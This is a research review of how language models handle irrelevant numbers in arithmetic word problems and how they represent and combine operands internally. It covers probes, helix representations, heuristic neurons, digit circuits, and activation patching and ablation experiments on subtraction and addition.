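Mirzadeh and colleagues conclude that models turn statements into operations without understanding them. They observed, for example, that models often treat a "discount" as multiplication whatever the context. The researchers who ran the re-test reply that the models are making a sensible guess about the question's purpose, since a question would not normally mention Oliver's five small kiwis unless they mattered.

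The two explanations overlap. In most school problems every number has a use, so a model trained on them will learn to use every number. That habit is both a surface pattern and a reasonable expectation about school problems. The disagreement is about what should happen once a model has evidence that the expectation no longer holds, at which point a reasonable solver would drop it.

The evidence for the reasonable-assumption view is mixed. Telling the models of 2023 to ignore irrelevant information helped them, as the view predicts. But Llama3-8b-instruct and Phi-3-medium didn't improve when given eight example questions with distractors, each with a solution that ignored the extra statement. A person would probably have understood after two or three. Some of the original distractors may have been faulty, but that would explain the low accuracy, not why the examples didn't help.

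The results for unrelated sentences are also hard to reconcile with the reasonable-assumption view. A reader has no good reason to think that a payment plan affects how many castles are in ruins, yet sentences of this kind lower the scores of most of the small models by about 6 to 16 points each. o3 and GPT-4o lose about two points, which a few accidentally altered problems could explain.

Prama and colleagues publish one response that is hard to see as a sensible guess. In the problem, Sentu has more toy cars than Mintu. If Sentu gave Mintu two, they would have the same number, but he takes two from Mintu instead and then has twice as many. Sentu therefore started with 14 and Mintu with 10. The "distractor" adds that they had fewer than 25 cars in total. This is arguably a genuine condition, but 10 and 14 already satisfy it. Gemini 2.5 Flash nevertheless switched to 6 and 10 and wrote that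 no other pair fitted. With those numbers, Sentu would end up with 12 cars, three times Mintu's 4. When a further sentence gave the price of a car, Gemini labelled the price irrelevant but repeated the wrong answer that the earlier sentence had led to.

A direct test would be to ask a model whether Oliver's small kiwis are among the kiwis he has. If it says yes but answers 185 to the original problem in a separate conversation, it was not assuming that small kiwis don't count. If it says no, its reading of the question is unusual but consistent. As with a missing number, the best response to an ambiguous distractor may be to give both possibilities, such as "190, or 185 if you leave out the small ones".

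Training experiments show that a model's use of irrelevant numbers depends strongly on its training examples. Yang and colleagues trained a 1-billion-parameter Llama on 30,000 GSM-DC problems of up to 15 steps, in separate runs with no distractors, few, many, or a mixture. The table gives step accuracy in per cent.

| Distractors in training | Tested without distractors | Tested with distractors | Tested with distractors, 16–22 steps |
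|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.0 | 35.9 | 13.2 |
| Light | 67.3 | 64.8 | 6.9 |
| Medium | 69.4 | 65.8 | 7.2 |
| Hard | 82.3 | 78.0 | 18.6 |
| Mixed | 78.1 | 73.2 | 15.3 |

The model trained without distractors lost 46 points when they appeared. After training with the hardest distractors, it lost only four points and did just as well as before on clean problems. A network of this size can therefore learn to ignore irrelevant numbers, and the earlier failure reflects the training data. That fits both explanations, since the model had learned from clean problems to treat every quantity as relevant.

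Training on hard distractors did not carry over well to longer problems. On problems with 16 to 22 steps, even the model trained this way got fewer than one in five solutions right. Length was the main obstacle, since the model's accuracy was only 19.9% on equally long problems without distractors.

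## How do models represent operands and combine them?

Since 2024, studies of open models have described numbers inside a language model as positions along a line, positions on several circles, patterns that activate particular neurons, or separate digits. These descriptions overlap a good deal, and together they suggest that a model stores a number's rough size and its last digit in partly separate ways, then works out those two parts of the answer in parallel. The evidence is stronger for addition than for subtraction, and nearly all of it comes from direct prompting.

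### A line for the rough size

*Language Models Encode the Value of Numbers Linearly* trained linear probes on addition problems with operands of 2 to 10 digits, using Mistral 7B and the 7B and 13B versions of Llama 2. The probes' predictions correlated strongly with the true operands in every layer, but more than half were off by at least 1%, and a more flexible probe did no better. Even a prediction within 1% could have the last two digits wrong, since 1% of 5,678 is about 57.

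To check whether the models use this information, the researchers pushed the residual stream in the direction that the probe associates with larger answers. Doing this in layers 14 to 19 of Mistral 7B raised the answer to four-digit additions in 73% of cases. Any larger number counted as a success, so the experiment shows that the direction affects the size of the answer, but not whether it encodes the exact value.

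Exact arithmetic along a line would be difficult anyway, because small errors in the positions are enough to give a neighbouring number. Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted a straight line to the vectors that GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, produces for the numbers 0 to 99. The fit was almost perfect (*R*² = 0.997), but adding two positions on this line gave the correct sum in fewer than 20% of problems with answers below 100. GPT-J itself solved more than 80% of them.

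### Circles for the exact value

Kantamneni and Tegmark found a second kind of structure. They recorded GPT-J's vectors for the numbers 0 to 360 and looked for repeating patterns with a Fourier transform, which splits a signal into waves of different lengths. The strongest short waves repeated every 2, 5 and 10 numbers. A wave of period 2 separates odd numbers from even ones, and a wave of period 10 follows the last digit. They added a period of 100, partly because people write numbers in base 10, and a linear term for size. The vector for a number *a* is then approximately

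$$h_a = C\,B(a)^\top, \qquad B(a) = \left[a,\ \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_1},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_1},\ \dots,\ \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_4},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_4}\right],$$

with *T* = 2, 5, 10 and 100. *B*(*a*) has nine entries, and the fitted matrix *C* turns them into a vector as long as the residual stream. Each cosine and sine pair places the number on a circle. One circle combined with the linear term would trace a coil, which is why Kantamneni and Tegmark call the whole structure a generalized helix.

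To test the formula, they replaced the real vector in the model with the approximate one. On addition problems, the approximate vector had 86% of the real vector's effect on the answer, compared with 37% for a polynomial with the same number of terms. A helix fitted to the numbers in random order had no such effect, so the formula's flexibility alone does not explain the result.

A number's position on a circle is an angle, and adding two numbers means adding their angles, as when the hand of a clock moves on by a few hours. In GPT-J, attention heads (mostly in layers 9 to 14) copy the two operands to the answer position. MLP blocks in layers 14 to 18 then build the helix of the sum, and later layers convert it into an answer. Kantamneni and Tegmark suspect that the MLP blocks use identities such as

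$$\cos(x+y) = \cos x\cos y - \sin x\sin y,$$

but they could not isolate this calculation inside the model. They also found the helix of the sum less influential in Llama 3.1 8B, which may use additional methods.

The hand would have to turn backwards for subtraction, but Kantamneni and Tegmark did not trace that process. The first stage looks similar to that of addition. *Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) reports that attention brings the operands of a subtraction to the answer position, often one at a time, and that the correct result appears only in late layers.

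### Working 52 − 17 on the helix

On the circle of period 10, each step is 36°. The number 52 is at position 2, or 72°, and 17 is at position 7, or 252°. Subtracting 252° from 72° gives −180°, which is the same angle as 180°, or position 5, the last digit of 52 − 17 = 35. The table shows the same calculation for the other parts of the helix, first with 17 and then with 27 instead.

| Part of the helix | 52 | 17 | 52 − 17 | 27 | 52 − 27 |
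|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Period 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Period 5 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Period 10 | 2 | 7 | 5 | 7 | 5 |
| Period 100 | 52 | 17 | 35 | 27 | 25 |
| Linear term | 52 | 17 | 35 | 27 | 25 |

The period-100 circle could in principle determine the answer alone, but neighbouring numbers are only 3.6° apart on it, so a small error would turn 35 into 34 or 36. They are 36° apart on the period-10 circle, so a model can take the last digit from the short periods and needs the period-100 circle and the linear term only to choose between 25, 35 and 45.

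Replacing 17 with 27 leaves its position on the three short circles unchanged. If the circles and the line point in roughly independent directions, as they mostly do in GPT-J, the squared distance between the vectors of two numbers that differ by *d* is about

$$c^2d^2 + \sum_T 4r_T^2\,\sin^2\!\left(\frac{\pi d}{T}\right),$$

where *r<sub>T</sub>* is the radius of each circle and *c* the strength of the linear term. If all the radii were 1 and the linear term were negligible, the squared distance from 17 would be 0.4 for 27 but 5.8 for 18. This gives a prediction about distractors: those a multiple of ten away from the correct operand should be the hardest to tell apart from it, and those exactly ten away the hardest of all.

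This prediction is inferred from the helix, and no published study appears to have tested it directly. It also depends on the circles' radii. Kantamneni and Tegmark found that circles with longer periods tend to be wider in GPT-J. If the period-100 circle were about four times as wide as the others, 18 would be as close to 17 as 27 is, even without the linear term. They do report that the similarity between GPT-J's number vectors rises and falls with a clear period of ten, while the average distance grows with the difference between the numbers.

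Errors in answers fit the prediction. When GPT-J gives a wrong number in an addition, the number is exactly 10 too low in 45.7% of cases and 10 too high in 27.9%. Kantamneni and Tegmark checked for faulty carrying and found no sign of it, so they suspect the step that converts the helix into an answer. In *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*, Levy and Geva (2024) gave Llama 3 8B additions with seven operands, and most of its errors were exact multiples of 10 or 100. These results show that the models confuse possible answers ten apart, but they don't establish whether the models also confuse operands ten apart.

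Another of Levy and Geva's experiments is a closer test of the prediction, because it involves numbers in the prompt. They asked Llama 3 8B which of two numbers was larger, using pairs that differed in a single digit. It was wrong on 6% of pairs that differed in the units digit, 3% that differed in the tens and 8% that differed in the hundreds. These results don't contradict the prediction that pairs such as 121 and 171 should be hard to tell apart, because comparing sizes depends on the linear term and the long periods, where these two numbers do differ. For the same reason, the task is a poor test of how easily a model would subtract 27 instead of 17.

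A direct test would add a distractor to the apple problem, such as "the bakery next door sold 27 apples", and vary only the number in it. If the prediction is right, the model should use 27 as the number of apples sold more often than 26 or 28. A model that ignores the distractor but makes an error of ten also answers 25, so the experimenter would have to subtract how often the model gives that answer without the distractor. The effect might also be small, since a model can use the surrounding words to identify each number's role, whatever its value.

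### Neurons that recognise ranges and remainders

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) examined individual neurons, the thousands of small units that make up an MLP block. An active neuron adds a fixed vector to the residual stream, which makes some answers more likely and others less likely. In Llama 3 8B, for example, one neuron activates on subtractions with results between 150 and 180, such as 226 − 68 = 158, and raises the probability of numbers in that range. Other neurons respond to an operand in a certain range, to a particular remainder (such as 0 when the first operand is divided by 2) or to a pattern of digits.

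A few neurons of this kind can together determine an answer that none of them determines alone. For 52 − 17, one neuron might favour results from 30 to 39, another odd results and a third multiples of 5, and only 35 fits all three. If 27 replaces 17, the result is 25, so the neurons for odd results and multiples of 5 stay active, but a neuron for results from 20 to 29 becomes active instead of the one for 30 to 39.

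Nikankin and colleagues describe how models do arithmetic as a "bag of heuristics". They studied all four basic operations in Llama 3 8B and 70B, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J, using only problems the models solved. In Llama 3 8B, about 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5%, were enough to preserve most of the model's support for the correct answer. They could assign 91% of the most important neurons to at least one type of heuristic. The criterion was somewhat loose, since a neuron qualified if the problems that activated it most overlapped by more than 60% with those the heuristic predicts, so many neurons follow their heuristic only roughly.

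Ablation supports the account better than the labels do. Removing all the neurons of one type lowered accuracy on matching problems by an average of 29 percentage points, from about 95%, and lowered it less on other problems. The remaining neurons evidently compensate for much of the loss.

Nikankin and colleagues expected the problems a model got wrong to match fewer heuristics than the ones it solved, but in a sample of 50 of each, they matched more. The difference was that the matching neurons gave the correct answer slightly less support in total. A model can therefore have neurons for every property of 35 and still give another answer. *Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers* (2025) suggests a possible earlier cause, linking some addition and subtraction errors to numbers whose input vectors a probe could not decode correctly.

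### Separate circuits for units, tens and hundreds

Levy and Geva proposed that models represent each digit of a number on its own circle. Their probes recovered all the digits about 91% of the time in Llama 3 8B and 92% in Mistral 7B. A probe that used a single circle with 2,000 positions for the whole number was right in fewer than 1% of cases. They also tried to change one digit of *x* in "*x* + 0 =" by moving it to the opposite side of its circle. Llama 3 8B produced exactly the intended number in 10% to 15% of cases and a close one in about half, so it may also store the digits in other ways.

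In *Modular Arithmetic*, Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues (2025) looked for the corresponding calculation. They selected MLP neurons whose activity depends on the digits in one column, for example on whether the units digits are 7 and 1, and copied that activity from one problem into another. The model should normally answer 347 + 231 with 578. When the activity of the units neurons is copied from 261 + 512 = 773, it should answer 573, keeping the 5 and the 7 but taking the 3 from the other problem.

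In subtractions, this swap changed the intended digit and nothing else in the following percentages of cases.

| Model | Units | Tens | Hundreds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 49.0 | 19.5 | 51.0 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 64.0 | 53.0 | 54.5 |
| Llama 3 70B | 20.5 | 7.5 | 10.5 |

All three models write a three-digit answer as one token, so their tokenizers don't force them to work digit by digit. The results for the two smaller models are good evidence that they still work digit by digit to some extent. The evidence for the 70-billion-parameter model is weak, since most swaps left its answer unchanged.

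Baeumel and colleagues used only problems without carrying or borrowing in these tests. In another experiment, with Llama 3 8B, they copied in a units column that should have caused a carry, such as 7 + 5 in place of 7 + 1. The units digit tended to change as intended, but the tens digit mostly stayed the same, so the carry must come from elsewhere in the network. They did not run the same test for borrowing, which 52 − 17 requires.

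### How much of this applies to subtraction?

The studies cover subtraction very unevenly.

| Study | Evidence on subtraction |
|---|---|
| *Language Models Encode the Value of Numbers Linearly* | probes, with results similar to addition |
| Kantamneni and Tegmark | effect of the helix on *a* − 23, in GPT-J |
| Levy and Geva | none |
| Nikankin and colleagues | full analysis of neurons |
| Baeumel and colleagues | full analysis of digit circuits, without borrowing |

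In problems of the form *a* − 23, the helix had 95% of the real vector's effect. The vector at "52" doesn't depend on the sign that follows, so the first operand has the same helix in subtraction as in addition, and the experiment shows only that the model uses it in subtraction too. Kantamneni and Tegmark always subtracted 23, so they did not test whether the second operand has the same structure after a minus sign.

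None of these studies included subtractions with negative answers. For 17 − 52, turning the period-100 hand back by 52 from 17 gives −35, the same position as 65. Pretrained models often write 35 without the minus sign, and none of the four accounts contains a step that would turn that position into 35.

### One mechanism or several?

The accounts differ partly because the researchers measured different things. The helix and the line describe vectors in the residual stream, while the heuristics describe the neurons that read from and write to those vectors. A neuron for odd results is a natural component of a period-2 circle, and a neuron for results from 30 to 39 responds to one section of the period-100 circle.

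Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) provide the best evidence for this connection in *Arithmetic in the Wild*. They found 28 neurons in layer 18 of Llama 3.1 8B that compute sums, and grouped them by the period with which their activity repeats. Each neuron writes to the circle with the matching period. The model uses the same neurons to work out which month is six months after August. It first computes 6 + 8 = 14, as in ordinary addition, and later layers convert 14 into February.

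When Feucht and colleagues copied this intermediate 14 into an ordinary addition, the model sometimes answered 114. They suggest that the model doesn't represent the hundreds in questions about months, because the sums are always small. The numbers 14 and 114 have the same position on every circle whose period divides 100, so the model can't distinguish them without the hundreds. The helix predicts the same kind of confusion between 17 and 27, on a smaller scale. The study covers only addition.

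Baeumel and colleagues similarly suggest that many heuristics are fragments of digit-by-digit arithmetic. In a small, informal analysis, they found a neuron for even results in their circuit for the units digit and one for results from 900 to 999 in their circuit for the hundreds digit.

The helix and digit-circuit accounts are also compatible on the units digit, because the period-10 circle represents the last digit, but they differ on the tens. On the period-100 circle, 19 and 20 are neighbours, so moving from one to the other needs no separate carry. In a digit-by-digit scheme, a carry has to change the tens digit from 1 to 2. The failed carry in Baeumel and colleagues' experiment seems to support the digit account, but it isn't decisive, because copying only the units neurons would also leave a period-100 circle unchanged if other neurons maintain it.

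Researchers also disagree about whether any of this amounts to an algorithm. Nikankin and colleagues accept that models use periodic features but see them as only part of a looser collection of rules, while Kantamneni and Tegmark see a systematic procedure. Counting the neurons involved can't settle the question, because the count depends on how researchers select them. Feucht and colleagues single out 28 in one layer and Nikankin and colleagues about 200 per layer, while the digit circuits of Baeumel and colleagues take up about 60% of the MLP neurons in a layer on average. It would be more informative to test models on problems where the two accounts imply different results, such as subtractions with long chains of borrows like the one in 524 − 125. A model using a general procedure should solve these about as well as other subtractions, whereas one using a collection of rules should fail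 wherever its rules are weak.

Models may differ in how they represent and combine operands. Juan, Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Readout*, studied the instruction-tuned Gemma 4 12B with its reasoning switched off. They searched layer 43 of 48 for a small set of directions that controls the answer, meaning that if a vector's components along those directions are replaced with those from another problem, the model gives that problem's answer. The directions that best matched the circles accounted for only 23% of the effect, compared with 84% in Llama 3.1 8B. This is evidence against the helix as a general account of language models. But Gemma writes one digit at a time, and layer 43 is close to the output, so the circles could still matter more in earlier layers. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) also finds that models with similar number representations can differ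 fundamentally in their functional structure. In models trained from scratch on addition, the tokenizer determined whether periodic features appeared.

Juan and colleagues also compared addition with subtraction. On average, directions learned from one operation had 77.3% as much effect on the other as that operation's own directions. By contrast, in Llama 3 8B, the two operations shared only about 9% to 20% of the top neurons in Baeumel and colleagues' digit circuits, and Nikankin and colleagues found that about 45% of the important neurons for each operation were unique to it. Different neurons may do the adding and the subtracting but write their results in a similar format. This would explain all three findings, but it remains a guess because the findings come from different models.

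### Do the same neurons work in word problems?

Most of these experiments used bare equations, whereas distractors and missing numbers usually appear in word problems. In July 2026, Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (*Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*) tested whether the same neurons do the arithmetic in equations and word problems. They gave three base Llama models (1, 3 and 8 billion parameters) the same calculations as equations, Python code and short word problems, all under direct prompting. They ranked the neurons in each format by their effect on the answer, then kept those that ranked highly in all three formats.

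For addition and subtraction, the 8-billion-parameter model kept almost all of its support for the correct answer when the researchers ablated the later-layer MLP neurons outside this shared set. They left the attention heads and earlier layers intact. Ablating only the shared neurons did far more damage than ablating the same number of randomly chosen neurons. The models seem to have one set of arithmetic neurons for all three formats.

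Whether each neuron does the same job in every format is less clear, especially for subtraction. Naganna and colleagues labelled the shared neurons using the heuristic types from Nikankin and colleagues. For addition, 53.9% of these neurons had exactly the same labels in all three formats, compared with 23.5% for subtraction. Both figures are well above the 5.2% and 0.9% that random labelling would give. A neuron can have several labels, and many of the other neurons had some labels in common across formats. Naganna and colleagues call the computation "largely form-invariant", which describes addition better than subtraction.

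Naganna and colleagues also looked at calculations that the model solved in one format but not in another. Copying the activity of about 50 shared neurons per layer from the successful run into the failed one corrected more than 97% of the errors in addition and subtraction, while copying the activity of randomly chosen neurons corrected almost none. They conclude that such failures come from the state of a shared circuit rather than from using a different one.

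The experiment doesn't show where the failure began. The shared neurons are in the later layers, where the model assembles its answer, so copying their activity may supply the finished result from the successful run. That would correct the output even if the failed run had gone wrong earlier, for example by bringing the wrong operand to the answer position. The published correction rates are for failed equations, using activity copied from code or word problems. The reverse case, correcting failed word problems with activity from equations, matters more for distractors. If a model solves 52 − 17 but answers the apple problem with 43, its subtraction neurons may have correctly subtracted 9 from 52.

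## What do masking and swapping operands inside the model show?

Researchers can find out where each number is at each stage of a calculation by swapping or hiding operands inside a model. On bare equations under direct prompting, an operand's value stays at its own token until the middle layers. Attention then copies it to the answer position, where later MLP blocks compute the result. In Llama-3-8B, two layers of copying are enough for most calculations, but the same two layers fail almost completely when a subtraction is part of a short story. The findings also depend on what researchers replace the operand with.

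### Copying 27 into 52 − 17

Activation patching needs two prompts that differ only in the part under study. Here the source is 52 − 27 = 25 and the target is 52 − 17 = 35. A patch takes four steps:

1. Run the model on "52 − 27 =" and save its activations.
2. Run it on "52 − 17 =" and record the probability of each answer.
3. Run it on "52 − 17 =" again, but overwrite one activation, such as the output of one MLP block at the equals sign, with the saved one.
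4. Check whether the answer has moved from 35 towards 25.

If it has, the copied activation carries something that distinguishes 27 from 17. To compare patches, researchers put the change on a scale from the target run to the source run:

$$\rho = \frac{\text{patched} - \text{target}}{\text{source} - \text{target}},$$

where each term is the log-probability of the source's answer, 25. Suppose this is −0.1 in the source run, −6.1 in the target run and −1.6 after the patch. Then

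$$\rho = \frac{-1.6 - (-6.1)}{-0.1 - (-6.1)} = \frac{4.5}{6.0} = 0.75.$$

A value of 0 means that the patch did not change the probability of 25, and 1 means that it made 25 as probable as in the source run.

Even with a ρ of 0.75, the model may well still answer 35, because a log-probability of −1.6 for 25 is a probability of about 20%, not 75%. The same ratio would be only 0.22 if it were calculated from probabilities instead of their logarithms. Log-probabilities are better at revealing a component that contributes part of the answer, but they can make a modest change look large.

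*Test, then Route* (2026), a study of how models follow conditional rules, therefore uses two measures. One has the same form as ρ but uses the gap between the scores of two possible answers, so it also reflects any drop in the old answer's score. The other counts how often the answer flips. It excludes cases where the two answers together have less than 30% of the probability, because the patch may have broken the model. The two kinds of measure can disagree. When Dalton patched between additions with opposite carries, the model never gave the predicted answer, but in an exploratory set of 15 pairs, the patches made the predicted digit slightly more probable relative to the original one.

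Researchers can also copy the whole residual stream at each token and layer in turn. Some of the results are known in advance. Copying the vectors at "52" and the minus sign changes nothing, because the two prompts are identical up to that point. Copying the vector at the second operand before the first layer is the same as typing 27 instead of 17, so ρ is 1. Copying the vector at the equals sign after the last layer copies the finished prediction, so ρ is also 1. The results are informative for the layers in between, where ρ falls at the operand and rises at the equals sign because the model is moving the number from one to the other.

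A high ρ at the equals sign doesn't show what information the model has moved there. The vector may hold the operand 27, which later layers still have to subtract, or it may already hold the result, 25.

### Telling operands from results

Stolfo and colleagues found a way to separate the two. Their main experiments used GPT-J, with four arithmetic operations, operands up to 300 and questions such as "How much is 11 plus 7?" after two solved examples. They called their approach causal mediation analysis, because it treats each component as a possible mediator between the question and the answer. For every token and layer, they copied the output of one MLP or attention block from one question into another with different operands. If *r* is the source's answer and *r′* the target's, the indirect effect of a component *z* is

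$$\mathrm{IE}(z) = \frac{1}{2}\left[\frac{P^*_z(r) - P(r)}{P(r)} + \frac{P(r') - P^*_z(r')}{P^*_z(r')}\right],$$

where *P* is a probability in the untouched target run and *P*\* the probability after the patch. The first term measures how much the source's answer gains and the second how much the target's answer loses.

Unlike ρ, this measure has no upper limit, and it is sensitive to small starting probabilities. In the example above, 25 rises from 0.2% to 20%, which makes the first term about 89. If 35 falls from 90% to 60%, the second term is 0.5, and the indirect effect is about 45. If 25 had instead started at 2% and risen to 20%, the effect would be only about 5. Stolfo and colleagues reached the same conclusions when they repeated the analysis with differences in log-probability, so their results don't seem to depend on this sensitivity.

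The effects were large in the first MLP block at the operand tokens and, at the last token, in the attention blocks in layers 11 to 18 and the MLP blocks around layer 20. This suggests that attention carries information from the operand tokens to the last token, where the MLP blocks then process it.

To find out which of these components hold the result, the team then chose pairs of questions with the same answer. A subtraction pair of this kind would be 52 − 17 and 61 − 26, which both give 35. With *r* = *r′*, and *x* as the ratio of the answer's probability after the patch to its probability before, the formula becomes

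$$\mathrm{IE} = \frac{1}{2}\left(x + \frac{1}{x} - 2\right).$$

This effect is zero if the patch doesn't change the probability of the shared answer, and positive if the patch raises or lowers it. Copying the first operand from 61 − 26 into 52 − 17 pushes the model towards 61 − 17 = 44, so 35 becomes less likely and the effect stays large. Copying a component that already holds the result replaces 35 with 35, so its effect should vanish.

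This happened to the late MLP blocks, meaning those in the second half of the layers, at the last token only. The table shows their share of the effect of all MLP blocks, on a logarithmic scale.

| Model | Different answers (%) | Same answer (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia 2.8B | 43.2 | 5.8 |
| GPT-J (6B) | 40.2 | 4.4 |
| LLaMA 7B | 36.1 | 7.5 |
| Goat (LLaMA 7B trained on arithmetic) | 33.5 | 7.4 |

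The attention blocks with the largest effects were much the same in both settings, which is expected if they carry operands rather than results. The late MLP blocks mattered far less in two tasks without arithmetic. Their share was 8.7% when the model only had to find a number in the prompt ("Paul has 5 pens and 8 cups. How many cups does Paul have?") and 4.2% when it had to recall a fact. Their larger role in arithmetic therefore can't be explained just by GPT-J having to write a number.

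The experiment gives less evidence about subtraction than about arithmetic in general, because the published shares pool all four operations. Every answer was also positive, and the model may process the sign of a negative answer through a different pathway.

### Hiding the operands until the middle layers

Patching shows that a component affects the answer, but not how much of the network the calculation needs. To investigate this, Mamidanna, Rai and colleagues (2025), in *All for One*, removed as much communication between tokens as they could while Llama-3-8B still answered correctly.

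They first hid the operands from one another in the early layers. Their method, context-aware mean ablation, replaces the vector at each token with an average over many problems that have the same token in the same place. For 52 − 17, the vector at "17" after some number of layers *L* becomes the average over problems such as 80 − 17 and 33 − 17:

$$\tilde{x}_t^{(L)} = \mathbb{E}\left[x_t^{(L)} \mid \text{token } t\right].$$

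The average still represents a 17 that follows a minus sign, but it contains nothing about the 52. The average at the equals sign contains nothing about either number. If the model still answers 35, it didn't need to combine or copy the operands in those first *L* layers.

The second method, attention-based peeking, restricts which tokens can attend to which. In the chosen layers, only the last token can attend to all the others, while the rest can attend only to themselves and the marker at the start of the text. After a few such layers, the same restriction applies to the last token.

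The team measured accuracy only on problems that the complete model solves. On *A* + *B* + *C*, Llama-3-8B's accuracy stayed high when the team hid the operands for the first 15 of its 32 layers, but collapsed when they hid them for the first 16. After those 15 layers, the last token needed access to the other tokens in only two layers, 15 and 16 (counting from 0). The table shows the same reduced network's accuracy on other calculations, in per cent.

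| Problem | Llama-3-8B, complete | Kept when reduced | Llama-3.1-8B, complete | Kept when reduced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *A* + *B* | 96.2 | 85.4 | 95.3 | 77.1 |
| *A* − *B* | 89.9 | 98.7 | 51.8 | 88.9 |
| *A* + *B* + *C* | 99.4 | 99.5 | 99.8 | 99.5 |
| *A* + *B* − *C* | 93.2 | 94.4 | 95.6 | 97.4 |
| *A* − *B* + *C* | 29.6 | 31.2 | 97.7 | 96.7 |
| *A* − *B* − *C* | 74.8 | 99.5 | 95.6 | 98.3 |

On *A* − *B*, the reduced Llama-3-8B still solved almost 99% of what the complete model solved. All answers were between 0 and 999, so this test doesn't cover negative results either. The weakest result is for *A* − *B* + *C* in Llama-3-8B, which even the complete model rarely solved.

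If a reduced network succeeds, its remaining connections are sufficient, but the complete model might normally use others. Mamidanna and colleagues therefore left the rest of the model intact and blocked the last token from attending to the other tokens in one layer at a time. Accuracy fell sharply on every task when they did this in layer 15, and on all but two when they did it in layer 16. The team could remove 59 of the 64 attention heads in these two layers and keep 95.5% accuracy on *A* + *B* + *C*. Among the most important heads, one attended mainly to the first operand, one to the second and one to the third.

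With three operands, every token except the last was cut off from the others throughout, so none of them could have held the sum *A* + *B*. The last token must have received all three numbers and combined them. This suggests that the model doesn't work out *A* + *B* first, store the sum at the token for *B* and add *C* later.

The transfer takes more layers in the older models. For GPT-J, the team chose nine layers of waiting followed by eight of transfer, in layers 9 to 16. These layers overlap with the attention layers that Stolfo and colleagues identified by patching and with those where Kantamneni and Tegmark saw heads copy the operands. The reduced GPT-J kept only about half of its correct subtractions, so the boundaries are less sharp than in Llama.

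Wording made little difference as long as it stated the operation directly. Llama-3-8B solved nearly all subtractions phrased as "The difference of 52 and 17 is" or as a question, and the reduced network kept all of them. The complete model also solved 99.4% of problems phrased as "John has 52 cookies. He gave Jane 17 cookies. John now has", but the reduced network kept only 2%. It also kept 2% when the subtraction was in a line of Python.

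Mamidanna and colleagues conclude that stories and code need additional components for understanding the text. If the averages came from the same story with other numbers, as they did for equations, the result supports a more specific conclusion. The averaged vectors would still contain the fixed parts of the story, such as John giving cookies away, and the reduced network would lack only the movement of these particular numbers through other tokens or layers. In a story, the model may attach each number to its owner or object before passing it to the last token, which would be part of operand binding. A bare equation hardly requires this step.

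### Do both operands have to arrive?

In Llama-3-8B, a separate attention head seems to move each operand to the answer position. *Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs* finds a less clear-cut pattern in GPT-NeoX-20B, an older model with 20 billion parameters. It mainly uses early decoding, which applies the model's output layer to the residual stream partway through the network and lists the tokens the model would predict if it stopped there.

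On additions such as 143 + 81, the first operand was the top prediction after some attention block in 49% of cases, and the second in 45%. Exactly one of the two appeared this way in 64% of cases. If all these figures refer to the same 500 problems, both operands appeared in about 15% and neither in about 21%. The pattern was similar for subtraction. GPT-NeoX-20B nevertheless solves two-operand problems well.

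The study suggests that the model treats the calculation like a function. On this reading, the model explicitly brings one operand to the answer position as an argument and holds the other in a less visible form, which it gradually transforms into the result. A simpler explanation is that early decoding misses the second operand. The method can only recognise a number in the form that the output layer uses to write it, and a model does not need to convert 17 into that form before subtracting it.

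Patching experiments in the same study support the simpler explanation. The researchers replaced one attention block's output at the last token with its output for a problem that differed by a single change, such as 78 + 93 instead of 78 + 62. They concluded that attention in layers 12 to 19 brings in information from the input. Early decoding first reveals an operand at around layer 21 on average, so the information can apparently be present at the last token before early decoding detects it.

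This matters for the study's result on three operands. The researchers reasoned that to solve problems like 75 + 16 − 48, the model should still need at least two visible operands if one can remain implicit. At most one operand was visible in 62% of samples, and accuracy was no higher than 12% on any of the four combinations of plus and minus. The researchers suggest that the model may fail because too little operand information reaches the answer position.

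The explanation is plausible but can't account for every failure. Accuracy was at most 12%, so the model failed on at least 88% of the samples, and in at least 26% of all samples it failed even though two or more operands were visible. The 62% figure also depends on the assumption that early decoding can miss one operand but not two. Comparing the number of visible operands in solved and unsolved problems would help test the explanation, but the model solved so few that this would take more than the study's 400 samples. A more direct test would be to copy the missing operand's activations to the answer position and check whether the model then gives the right answer.

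Training can change how a model handles three operands. Stolfo and colleagues trained Pythia 2.8B on a small set of three-operand problems, which raised its accuracy to about 40%. The late MLP blocks' share of the effect rose from 13.5% to 24.7%. When the two problems had the same answer, the trained model's share was 13.6%, a drop of about half, compared with a drop of roughly 80% to 90% for two operands. These blocks may therefore hold operands or partial results as well as the final answer in longer calculations.

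### Noise, averages and real numbers

The result of hiding an operand depends on what replaces it. Mamidanna and colleagues tried four alternatives to their context-aware averages: copying the initial vector for "17" directly into the middle of the network, averaging over random tokens, letting each token see only itself and the start marker, and running each token through the early layers alone. The reduced network solved nothing with any of them. These failures alone would have suggested that the operands must interact from the first layers. But the early layers apparently still compute general information, such as that a token is a number in a subtraction, and the context-aware average preserves it.

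Patching involves a similar choice between random noise and a valid replacement, which Zhang and Nanda compare in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023). Their noise consists of random values added to a word's input vector, with a standard deviation three times that of the vectors in the dataset. Their replacement is another word that produces an ordinary sentence. In one task, the model should continue sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to" with "Mary". Adding noise to the second "John" lowered the average probability of the right name from 48.1% to 12.9%.

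Adding noise to the 17 in 52 − 17 produces a vector that may not represent any number. The noisy problem then has no correct answer of its own, so an experimenter can test whether a patch restores 35 but not whether it produces a second answer, such as the 25 that comes from replacing 17 with 27. (To compare the two methods, Zhang and Nanda used the wrong answer from the replacement sentence in both conditions.) Noise also gives later layers an input unlike anything from training, and a component might respond to the unfamiliar input rather than to the loss of the number. Replacing 17 with 27 avoids both problems, since every activation in the source run is one that the model produces on an ordinary subtraction.

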